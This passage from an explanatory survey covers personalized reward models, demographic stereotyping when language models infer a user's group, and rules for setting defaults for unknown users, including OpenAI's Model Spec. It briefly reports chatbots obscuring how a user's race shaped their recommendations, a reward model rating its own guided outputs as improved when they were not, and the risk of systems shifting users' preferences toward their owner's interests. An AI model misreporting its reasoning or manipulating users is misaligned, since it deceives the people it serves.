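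Among people with at least five comparisons, Ryan and colleagues' later filters kept 32% of comparisons from PRISM and 13% from Chatbot Arena. If P-GenRM, before averaging repeated scorings, beat the shared reward only on the comparisons that were kept, its advantage across all of these people's comparisons would be about 0.7 points in each dataset. This estimate is rough because the advantage might not be zero on the removed comparisons.

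A small average gain could still matter. Personalization is meant for questions like the one about bereavement, and a model's accuracy on other questions does little for a person who cares about that answer. But the filtered figures don't measure how much difference a typical user would notice. The last filter also removes easy comparisons while keeping many that users answered carelessly, so the remaining choices are probably less consistent, which would lower the highest accuracy a model could reach.

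Filtering does not fully explain why P-GenRM succeeded where Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit, because their personal rewards lost to the shared reward even on the filtered data. A more likely explanation is that P-GenRM can infer a user's reasons from the text of their past choices, whereas a personal term has to be estimated from a few comparisons without using the meaning of the text.

Simulated users exaggerate the benefits of personal rewards in a different way. Their preferences are perfectly consistent, so a model can in principle predict them with 100% accuracy, and they often fall into a few types that differ along dimensions the researchers chose. Beating a shared reward on such data shows that a method can separate opposed preferences when they exist.

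### Answers written to satisfy one person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes the uncertainty about what each person wants by using the person's own account of what they needed. It contains 2,830 questions from an online question-and-answer forum, each with a list of criteria drawn from the asker's account. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer to satisfy the criteria and another to avoid them. Human annotators rated both answers highly for factual accuracy, but on the personal criteria, the answers written to satisfy them averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

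With no information about the user, the best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. When it was given the criteria, it scored about 98% to 99%.

The first figure therefore shows how well a model can do without personalization. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance result to criteria that most people would share, such as clear structure. General quality may also have helped, since annotators rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful (4.3 to 4.6) than the chosen ones (4.9 or more).

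The gap of more than 20 points shows how much it helps to know exactly what a user wants from a particular answer. Inferring this from the user's history is much harder. Adding the raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate, but accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. Asking users what they need may be the more practical way to close the gap.

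### Why better accuracy need not give a better policy

Held-out accuracy averages over all the pairs in a test set, but optimizing a policy favors the responses with the highest rewards, so a rare mistake in the reward model can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one kind of bad response, which makes up 5% of a policy's output. Only 9.5% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most 9.5 points. But choosing the highest-reward response from 16 samples will return a bad one 56% of the time.

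Rezk and colleagues measured how well reward accuracy predicts a policy's behaviour. They used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each candidate next word. This takes much less compute than training a policy for every user. A method's policy accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the combined score ranks the user's preferred response higher.

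They compared the two measures by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on the summaries, depending on the size of the language model, and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. At 0.08, the measures agree about which of two methods is better 54% of the time, and at 0.31 about 65% of the time. Poddar and colleagues' method was almost 10 points less accurate than the shared reward on the PRISM comparisons used for this test, yet it guided policies about equally well.

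Policy accuracy is measured on existing responses, so Rezk and colleagues also built a dataset where they could check what the model wrote. Each user is a researcher, and the model has to write a title for their abstract in their style. A shared reward model with 85% accuracy and a personal one with 66% accuracy led to titles that overlapped equally with the researchers' real ones. This dataset is a weak test of personal taste because each rejected title came from a different paper on a similar subject, so a shared reward could often reject it for not fitting the abstract.

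For language models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples of the author's past preferences in the prompt worked better than using any reward. With 7 billion parameters, the word-overlap score was 48.9, against 46.0 for the best reward-guided method and 45.5 with no personalization. Dong and colleagues had found that a model of similar size performed at chance when predicting preferences from retrieved examples. But they used an older model, Llama 2, and its task was to choose between responses.

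The shared reward model scored 99.9% of the titles it guided as improved, although their overlap with the real titles barely changed. Evaluating outputs with the same reward model that guided them would have hidden the problem.

These results cover only reward-guided decoding, which requires scoring unfinished text. Zhang and colleagues instead trained policies with P-GenRM and had three language models rate how well the outputs fit individual users. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, above the score of a 70-billion-parameter model without this training. The study did not include a policy trained with a shared reward, so the gain may have little to do with personalization.

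Ma and colleagues trained policies with six general reward models and ranked the policies by how well their answers met users' criteria. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the reward models' accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for accuracy on the two halves of PersonalRewardBench. But with six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate of the six produced the second-best policy.

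### What a fair comparison would need

Both kinds of reward should be trained on the same comparisons from the same raters, start from the same language model, and be allowed the same amount of reasoning before scoring. The shared reward needs as much tuning as the personal one. Giving the personal reward another user's history is a useful extra check. If accuracy doesn't fall, the improvement doesn't come from information about the user.

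Some questions should appear twice, far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answer, to estimate how accurate a model could be given how consistently people answer. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether 65% accuracy is a failure or nearly as good as possible. The test should also include people whose ratings weren't used in training, and report results by how much of each person's rating history the model is given, starting from none.

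Researchers should report results separately for raters who often disagree with the majority. Community Alignment could support this because it includes many prompts that several people judged. Researchers should identify these raters from one set of comparisons and test on another, since some people will appear to be in the minority only because they chose carelessly in the first set.

The test must also include enough comparisons. If two reward models make different predictions on 20% of them, detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy with 80% power takes about 3,900, and more if many come from the same people. Ryan and colleagues' margin of error on Chatbot Arena was about 5 points.

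Finally, users should judge the policies' responses themselves. In a blind test, each person could choose among three responses: one guided by their own reward, one by the shared reward and one by a stranger's.

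## Stereotyping when a model infers the user's group

Few users have supplied the history that the better personalized reward models need, so a system may instead guess what kind of person is asking. A language model can do this from hints in the conversation, even without a personalization feature.

Suppose a bereaved user mentions singing in a church choir, and a model infers that she is religious. Four different things can go wrong:

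- The guess may be wrong, because she sings there for the music.
- The guess may be right, but she may not be typical. In the earlier example, 30% of religious raters preferred the secular answer.
- The model may give nearly every religious user the faith answer, making the group look more uniform than it is. Nobody can see this from one reply, only by comparing the replies that many users receive.
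- She may have asked how to cancel her late husband's phone contract, in which case her religion is irrelevant.

More accurate guessing would fix only the wrong guess.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The case against adapting to an inferred group has three premises and a conclusion:

- The user has not declared the attribute, so the system guesses it from cues.
- The guesses are wrong more often for some groups than for others.
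- People within a group want different things.
- Therefore, a system that gives users what suits the average member of their inferred group will serve many of them badly.

The argument also assumes that the guess changes the answer, which needs its own evidence.

A hypothetical system serves two groups of equal size. In group A, 60% of people want style X and 40% want style Y, and in group B the percentages are reversed. The system guesses a user's group correctly 80% of the time and uses the style that most people in the guessed group want. A user from either group then gets the style they want with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

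| What the system does | Suited in group A | Suited in group B | Suited overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style X for everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Style Y for everyone | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Style typical of the guessed group | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Style typical of the true group | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The conclusion holds here, since adapting gives 44% of users the wrong style. But giving everyone the same style would be wrong for 50% of users, whichever style is chosen, so the argument doesn't show that adapting is worse than not adapting.

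If the model guesses a user's group correctly with probability q, and a share p of each group wants that group's typical style, the share of users who get the style they want is ½ + 2(q − ½)(p − ½). With q = 0.8 and p = 0.6, that share is 56%, and perfect guessing would raise it only to 60%. Most of the failures therefore come from differences within the groups, not from wrong guesses.

The average also doesn't show which users are served worse. People who want their own group's typical style get it 80% of the time, but those who want the other style get it only the 20% of the time that the system mistakes their group.

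### Guessing from cues

Some models will guess a user's demographics from a question that contains no explicit clue to them. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 language models 212 questions of this kind, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the asker's gender, race, class, location and education. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok-4 and GPT-4.1 mini named a category almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models mostly guessed that the asker was male, White, well off, urban and highly educated.

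Because the researchers told the models to look for demographic cues, the audit mainly measures how willing models are to guess when asked. To partly check unprompted behaviour, they had three models answer each question with no gender specified, then answer it for a man and for a woman. The answers with no gender specified were slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The question's topic could explain this even if the guess did not affect the answer, since a question about cybersecurity might lead both to a guess of "male" and to an answer like the one written for a man.

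In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used a simple trained classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's group from the internal activations of three small models during 14,000 scripted conversations. The simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of which were stereotypically linked to a group. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

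Users would seldom have noticed the stereotyping, because when they asked directly about their race, gender, age or class, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", the story featured Korean street food and K-pop.

Ordinary conversations contain weaker cues to a user's group than names or explicit labels do. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) placed real conversations by Black participants from the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets before a new question, then asked three models for the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The models answered "Black" less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave that answer 9% to 36% of the time when the cue was a name typical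 of Black Americans, depending on the list of names, and 99% of the time when the cue was an explicit label.

A model can infer more from a long history. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them. The researchers removed messages in which users stated their demographics and asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each person's gender, age bracket and country from the rest. Among the users whose gender it inferred correctly, the first 5% of the history was enough for half. So the first premise holds for long histories and for strong cues, but a few ordinary exchanges may not lead a model to any guess about race.

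### Whom the guesses get wrong

Zaman and Garimella provide the clearest evidence that errors are uneven across groups. The model correctly identified 89% of men but only 50% of women. It placed 95% of Indian users in the right country, compared with 53% of Pakistani users, whom it often took for Americans or Britons. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Its written explanations treated technical questions as a sign that a user was male, technical skill as a sign that they were Western, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and contemporary interests as a sign that they were young.

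Two thirds of the participants were men. A system that leans towards guessing the larger group makes fewer mistakes overall but more about the smaller group, so its average accuracy can be high even when results for a minority are poor. If groups A and B were men and women and the system guessed this accurately, the typical style it chose would suit 58% of men but only 50% of women. That is no better than chance for women, but still better than giving everyone the men's typical style.

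Models also fill in details that have little to do with any group. In *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), 12 models received three facts about each of 150 invented people, then wrote texts such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by how well the three facts supported them. On average, 26% of claims restated the facts, about 33% were reasonable inferences, 10.5% relied on a stereotype, and 31.1% had no basis. The last two categories, counted together as unsupported, made up 35% to 49% of claims depending on the model. A human annotator who checked 400 claims agreed with Claude 95% of the time about which were unsupported.

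The tasks partly explain these high rates. Describing a stranger's home from three facts requires inventing details, and 58% of claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27% in choosing a birthday gift. An unsupported claim may still be true. Stereotypes were most common in the descriptions of homes, where they accounted for 20% of claims. For example, a model described a software engineer's home as a modern, functional flat.

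A third of the fictional people fitted common stereotypes and another third defied them, like a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. Models made more unsupported claims about the people who fitted stereotypes (45% versus 37%), perhaps because a fact that contradicts a stereotype makes a model less likely to fill in the rest of it. A system that corrected only guesses about group membership would leave most of the unsupported claims in place.

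### Individuals and prototypes

The studies of raters found that attributes predict individual judgements only weakly, so people within a group differ. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle that variety, using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values. Seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions, once with no information about the person and once with a profile giving attributes such as age, education and occupation.

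The researchers measured accuracy as the average correlation between predicted and real answers. They also measured how often a model's predicted answers for a person were closer to their group's median answers than the person's real answers were. Using a random group member's answers as the predictions would give a rate of about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Closer to group, profile | Closer to group, conversation |
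|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, but the same five also shifted individuals' predicted answers towards those of their groups. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to test whether demographics caused this shift. For these five models, the shift was significantly more frequent with the real labels than with the shuffled ones on all six attributes tested. Six of the seven models gave answers that varied less within groups than real people's answers did, and five exaggerated the differences between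 groups.

A model can have a high rate without making a mistake, because the best prediction from a profile alone lies near the middle of what similar people say. A system that always predicted the group's median answers would score 100%. The harm comes from treating such a prediction as the person's own view. Qwen2.5 7B's rate is harder to justify, because the profile made its predictions less accurate and still moved them closer to the group for 69% of people.

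The researchers then replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments (the table averages the two). All seven models became less likely to move people towards their group, and five fell below 50%. This is a partial remedy at best, because accuracy fell in most models compared with the profile, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did worse than with no information at all. Answers can move away from the group's median without getting closer to the person's own. GPT-5 had written the users' side of the conversations from the demographic profiles, so they probably contained little information about a person's actual values beyond what the profile implied.

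A smaller test used 80 real conversations from PRISM and four of the models. For three of the models, the conversations led to answers significantly further from the group average than profiles did. The test measured only this distance, so it doesn't show whether the answers were closer to what the participants believed.

### When a cue changes the answer

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots often change their recommendations when they infer a user's race. It tested seven chatbots with about 120,000 requests for advice on universities or city neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it, and others left it out. If a user mentioned something associated with a racial group, the chatbots recommended places with significantly more residents or students of that race. Using a dialect had a smaller effect that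 was only sometimes significant. When users asked whether their race had affected the recommendations, the chatbots' replies obscured its influence.

The chatbots also narrowed the options for users who stated their race. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the study's three cities, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested contained more than half.

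*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) reports a similar effect for film recommendations. The researchers compared matched conversations with and without cues in five models. Cues associated with Black users or with children changed the recommendations in every model, while cues associated with White users changed them in none. Larger changes in a model's internal activations went with larger changes in its recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

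Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to what the user said. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, reveals an interest as well as a possible identity, and a model can suggest a film that reflects that interest without guessing the user's race.

To test how the choice of cue affects a model's answers, Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for medical, salary or legal advice in cases where the user's race and gender should make no difference. They signalled the same group through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels, and measured how each cue changed the answers. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it was meant to signal. The changes had an average correlation of about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race, while the correlation between the two races with the same kind of cue was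 about 0.98.

Even the direction of apparent bias depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue indicated significantly better outcomes for Black users and another indicated significantly worse ones. The same happened for gender in eight of the nine combinations. Testing race with only one cue would have given a different result from the majority of cues about a third of the time.

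OLMo 2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than the other models' answers. Wording can therefore affect an answer without any measurable guess about the user's group, so stopping a model from guessing would not remove every difference between answers. A study with only one kind of cue, such as Yan and colleagues' scripted mentions of food, hobbies and culture, can show that the cue affects answers but not whether the inferred group does.

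### Adaptation that the question does not call for

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that take spoken questions, where the voice suggests the speaker's age and gender. In one test, the models chose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations without being asked to consider who was speaking. In another, the researchers told the models to adapt to the speaker, for instance when choosing between a men's and a women's razor.

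The models that personalized more for gender when asked also stereotyped more when not asked. The relationship was weaker for age. Adding the speaker's age or gender as text generally improved personalization and increased stereotyping. Qwen3-Omni could recognize 88% of elderly speakers from their voices, but it chose the stereotypical continuation for them only 53% of the time, close to an even split. This rose to 85% when the age was given as text, so a model may appear fair only because it isn't using the age information in the voice.

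The evidence suggests a trade-off but does not firmly establish it, since it comes from eight models and synthetic voices. The gender test also rewards any use of gender, because the correct answer is always the one that matches the speaker.

Ambilduke and colleagues consider demographic adaptation appropriate only when the user requests it. This test is clear but too strict as a general rule, because a poor student who has never heard of a grant would not know to ask an assistant to take income into account.

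Adaptation can make a model leave out useful information even when it knows the user's attributes. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a user profile reduced the share of useful items included in answers from 87% to 34% for GPT-5.4 and from 87% to 47% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The likelihood that a useful item would be left out varied with attributes such as the user's gender, age and physical health. The researchers supplied the profiles, so better guesses about the user would not have prevented these omissions.

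### What carries over to reward models

All of these experiments tested language models that answer users. A rater-conditioned reward model is trained with attributes that raters reported themselves, so the system has to guess a value for u only when it serves someone whose attributes it doesn't know. The uneven errors that Zaman and Garimella measured would arise in those guesses.

The problem of variety within groups also applies here, because everyone with the same group label gets the same reward. Training can then make their answers even more uniform. For group A, a reward that exactly reproduces the 60–40 split is about 0.41 higher for style X than for the other style. With β at 10 and a base model that uses both styles equally often, the trained policy uses X about 98% of the time.

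A reward model trained on pooled ratings does not prevent stereotyping either. Its input still includes any name, dialect or hobby in the prompt, and it can learn to rank answers differently depending on those cues.

Fewer studies test reward models directly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared the scores that 16 reward models gave to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical text. Twelve significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 preferred occupational ones, and none preferred the anti-stereotypical text in either category. For race, seven preferred the stereotypical text and seven preferred the anti-stereotypical text. These tests cover statements about people in general, so they don't show how a reward model treats a particular user. However, a policy trained on such rewards would have an incentive to produce stereotypes.

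Adding a group description to an existing reward model's prompt does not reliably make the model represent that group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompts steering them towards a target group were not enough to correct this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that demographic information made predictions of which response a person would choose less accurate. The accuracy gains that Zhong and colleagues found for survey answers may therefore not extend to preferences between responses.

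### Alternatives to guessing the group

A model could use a person's own history instead of guessing their group. In the example with styles X and Y, choosing a style by group suits only 60% of users, even when the model knows the group perfectly. If people choose the style they want 75% of the time, following a single past choice between X and Y would suit 75%. But the past choice has to be relevant, and most history concerns something else. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people had a median of six conversations each, and personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while improving the pooled prediction added 1.11 points.

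A user's history can also reintroduce guesses based on group membership, because it contains the cues models use to make them. Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. One profile still described the user as having an urban professional lifestyle after the user had mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time. This was a pilot with two invented users, and the researchers instructed the models to keep earlier entries. They recommend labelling each entry as stated by the user, inferred from evidence or generated without evidence, so that a system doesn't treat guesses as facts.

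Users could instead declare their attributes or correct the system's guesses. In the conversations scripted by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the models mostly retained an identity the user had stated, but stereotypical topics sometimes overrode it. According to the probe, Llama assigned the wrong gender to as many as 39% of users who had stated theirs. When the researchers adjusted the models' activations towards the stated identity, it became the most likely one in at least 77% of conversations.

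Users will find it hard to discover and correct a guess about their group if a chatbot denies using it. Even a correct label solves only the problem of wrong guesses. Explicit labels increased stereotyping in the speech models, and a user who truthfully says they belong to group A still has a 40% chance of wanting style Y. Users would do better to state their preference directly.

A model can also decline to adapt when it is unsure. Panda and colleagues added an instruction to abstain without sufficient evidence, and most guesses about gender and race disappeared. But a model that states no guess may still act on one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models towards having no information about the user, answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing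 the internal signal for a cue often worked better, but whether this changed the effects of other cues depended on the model and the attribute.

Models do have some ability to recognise weak evidence. When Sun and colleagues prompted them to list what they could infer and link each inference to a fact, the judge rejected fewer than 5% of the inferences. But even when a system can identify the user's group with certainty, it should often not adapt, because the decision should depend on how reliably it can predict the user's preference. In the example, a threshold based on confidence about the group would permit adaptation that fails 40% of the time.

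Even when a model doesn't adapt to the user's group, a pooled reward may fit one group's preferences better than another's. Giving everyone style X suits 60% of group A and 40% of group B, while adapting to the imperfect group guess suits 56% of both. Kantharuban and colleagues found that when requests contained no hint of race, the recommendations were close to those that White users received. White users got similar suggestions whether or not they mentioned their race, while others had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that matched their group. Yan and colleagues' finding that White cues had no effect on film recommendations fits the same pattern.

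The argument against guessing a user's group therefore does not justify a pooled reward. When the choice is between two known styles, the system can ask one extra question to find out which the user wants.

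## Whose values govern when the user is unknown

A rater-conditioned reward can score the same reply differently for poor and well-off students, but a new user may have said nothing about money. An assistant advising on college must still either mention a grant or leave it out, and each choice suits some possible users better than others. So even with conditioning, the developer still has to aggregate, by weighing the interests of the different people who could have asked the same question.

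### A default needs a population and a rule

Suppose the developer wants the highest average utility. If the user is of type t with probability P(t), the best reply y is the one that maximises

Σ P(t) · u(t, y), summed over all types t.

This is the earlier formula for average utility, with probabilities in place of population shares. With no information about the user, the probabilities equal the population shares. As more information becomes available, the probabilities concentrate on fewer types, but the conflict disappears only when all the remaining types want the same reply.

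Let p be the chance that the student is poor. Mentioning the grant is worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, and leaving it out is worth 0. The assistant should mention the grant whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%, so it should mention it at the base rate of 20%.

Now suppose that 400 of every 1,000 students mention a private tutor, and that only 20 of those 400 are poor. For a student with a tutor, p falls to 5% and mentioning the grant is worth −0.45, so the assistant leaves it out. For the other 600 students, p rises to 30%, so the assistant still mentions it. Total utility rises from 1,200 to 1,380 units because 380 well-off students no longer read something irrelevant, but the 20 poor students with tutors, who perhaps got them through a charity, lose 10 units each.

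In this example, the 5% estimate is exactly right, and the assistant uses it as the rule requires. Better guessing could help those 20 students only by telling them apart from the other 380.

Other rules respond to p differently:

| Rule | When the assistant mentions the grant | p = 20% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | If p is above 1/11 | Yes | No |
| Pooled reward or majority vote | If p is above 1/2 | No | No |
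| Answers in proportion to support | With probability p | 20% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Never | No | No |
| Smallest maximum regret | 10 times in 11 | Usually | Usually |

The results of the last two rules do not depend on p unless it is 0 or 1. Under the regret rule, a poor student with a tutor is as likely to hear about the grant as anyone else, but every student has that same chance of hearing about it even if only one in a million is poor.

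The threshold of 1/11 also depends on the utilities. If the grant were worth 30 units to a poor student, the threshold would be 1/31, or about 3%, and the assistant would mention the grant to students with tutors too. The developer can't learn this ratio from comparisons and has to find it elsewhere, for instance from the size of the grant and the cost of college.

### Whose interests count

The 20% base rate is the share of the assistant's users who are poor, and the example has so far assumed the same share among raters. Suppose instead that only 5% of raters are poor, and that 40% of all students who might use the assistant are. For the last row of the table, suppose also that the grant has a fixed number of awards, so every user who wins one takes it from an equally poor student elsewhere.

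| Whose interests count | Average effect of mentioning the grant | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | −0.45 | Leave it out |
| Current users | +1.2 | Mention it |
| All potential users | +3.4 | Mention it |
| Current users and the applicants they displace | −0.8 | Leave it out |

Raters are the easiest group to count because the developer already has their judgements. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must generalise from the sampled raters to a broader population of users. If the two populations differ, collecting more judgements from the same raters will only make the developer more certain of the wrong default.

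Counting current users can make a bad default look right. If the assistant never mentions financial aid, poor students may stop using it. Once their share falls below 1/11, not mentioning aid maximises the average utility of the remaining users.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, take the broadest view and count everyone a system affects, which often means the public at large. They also think each group's weight may need to change from one decision to another. In the first decision they list, whether to build the system at all, the people it will affect may matter more than its future customers.

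This is hard to object to in principle, but the data do not support it, because no comparison between two replies records the student who lost an award because somebody else heard about it. The sum in the last row is also the same whichever poor student gets the money, but someone who wants aid to reach students without well-informed parents would care which student gets it.

### Personalizing within bounds

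Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. She would let models adapt to individuals within limits that apply to everyone, and calls this bounded personalization. Her test is whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects others.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
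|---|---|---|
| Clearly appropriate to personalize | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | Follow the user's preference |
| Requires safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people | Adapt openly, and let users inspect and contest what the system has learned |
| Must remain universal | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | Ignore the user's preference |

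One of the six objections Gârbacea answers is that pooled models already satisfy most people. She replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare these models with, and that averages hide the people whom the models serve badly. The second point is sound, but it supports personalization only if a personal reward would serve those people better, and in the tests with real raters described earlier, it often didn't.

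She responds to concerns about computing power and data by citing methods that adapt a model by changing few of its parameters, including a system that serves thousands of such adaptations on one graphics processor. This addresses the concern about computing power better than the one about data, because her examples of learning from a few samples don't show that a few choices will reveal an individual's values. She answers the objection that preferences are unstable by separating fairly stable ones, such as communication style, from those that should vary with the situation, such as how much detail someone wants. Some people would improve models' general abilities first, but she replies that for many uses adapting to the user is part of performing well.

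The remaining two objections are harder to dismiss. One is that if every user gets a different model, regulators and auditors lose a common standard to check models against. Gârbacea replies that the bounds keep a common standard for accuracy and safety. They do, but an auditor would still have to verify that the bounds hold for every kind of user.

Critics also fear that detailed profiles will help systems manipulate people. Gârbacea accepts this danger and describes how a system might slowly shift users' preferences towards ones that suit its owner. But she adds that a model built for the majority also manipulates people, by making them more alike. This reply doesn't remove the concern, because only a personal profile shows which argument will work on a particular person.

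The bounds give less guidance than they seem to when the user is unknown. Gârbacea writes that personalization helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. That can be true when the system knows what each person wants. When it doesn't, mentioning the grant makes the reply somewhat worse for well-off students, but leaving it out hurts poor students more. She suggests that an uncertain system behave conservatively or ask, but it isn't obvious which of the two replies is conservative.

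The grant also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Leaving it out could count as a matter of emphasis, which she would personalize, or as a failure to give important information. And somebody still has to decide what any behaviour that "must remain universal" should be, which is the aggregation problem again.

### A declared jury

Another approach keeps individual reward models but uses a chosen group of them to select each reply. In Jury Learning (2022), the system's operator picks the annotators whose predicted votes count. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the idea to language models and to values that change over time.

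Her method first fits a personal reward for each annotator from shared reward functions, as LoRe does. When a user asks something, the language model drafts several different responses. Each juror's reward model ranks them, a voting rule picks the winner, and the system returns it. To change the jury later, the developer collects a small set of comparisons from new people and fits only their weights, without retraining the shared functions.

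Freedman tested the procedure with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She set their weights on six moral dimensions by hand. Juries of 30 chose between responses about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. When each century supplied a third of the jury, the rules picked the same winner on only one of the three questions.

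For gender equality and marriage, the mixed juries' choice depended on whether the voting rule relied on first-place votes. Plurality and instant runoff most often picked the response that the 16th-century juries had favoured, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule most often picked the 20th-century favourite. The choice also depended on which jurors were drawn. On the marriage question, the most common winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of 200 randomly drawn mixed juries.

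A jury's advantage is that people can see and dispute these choices. An auditor can check who sat on the jury, how each member's reward ranked the responses and which rule combined the rankings, whereas a pooled reward leaves no such record.

However, rankings don't show how strongly jurors feel. A representative jury of 30 students would have 24 well-off members and 6 poor ones, and any rule that treats jurors equally would leave the grant out. To reverse the result, the developer would have to give poor students more than half the seats. That may be justified, because poor students have ten times as much at stake, but the developer would have to justify it on grounds other than the votes.

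A jury also goes out of date. Freedman proposes drawing jurors from the last ω rounds of data collection, and proves that the gap between the jury's preferences and the current population's is at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1) · δ / 2,

where δ is the most that the population can change in one round. With a window of five rounds, the last term is 2δ. A longer window supplies more jurors, which reduces sampling error, but their average age rises.

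Freedman presents the experiment as a proof of concept. The simulated annotators' preferences really were weighted sums of the six dimensions, and the rewards fitted to them ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. Rewards fitted to individual real raters have been much less accurate, so a juror's modeled vote may often differ from the vote that person would have cast.

### Defaults that developers publish

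AI companies already set defaults for unknown users. OpenAI publishes its defaults in the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the model's "best guess" when neither the user nor the company running the application has specified a preference. Making that guess still requires assumptions about who the users are and how much weight to give each of them.

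The document distinguishes rules by how easily people can change them:

- Hard rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic or physical harm, apply whatever anyone asks.
- Defaults on matters such as truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone gives an explicit instruction.
- Defaults on matters such as tone and style can also change in response to hints.

Under these rules, the model may adopt a tone that suits the bereaved user who mentions a church choir, but it should not start to assert that her husband is in heaven unless she asks it to write from that point of view. OpenAI's reason is transparency. If the model changes its factual stance only when explicitly asked, the user knows that it has changed.

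OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision drops most style rules but leaves most of the remaining rules as defaults that people can change.

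A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memories and past conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the changes, a model should not use a fact about someone just because the fact is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the fact is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. It should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, and it should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred.

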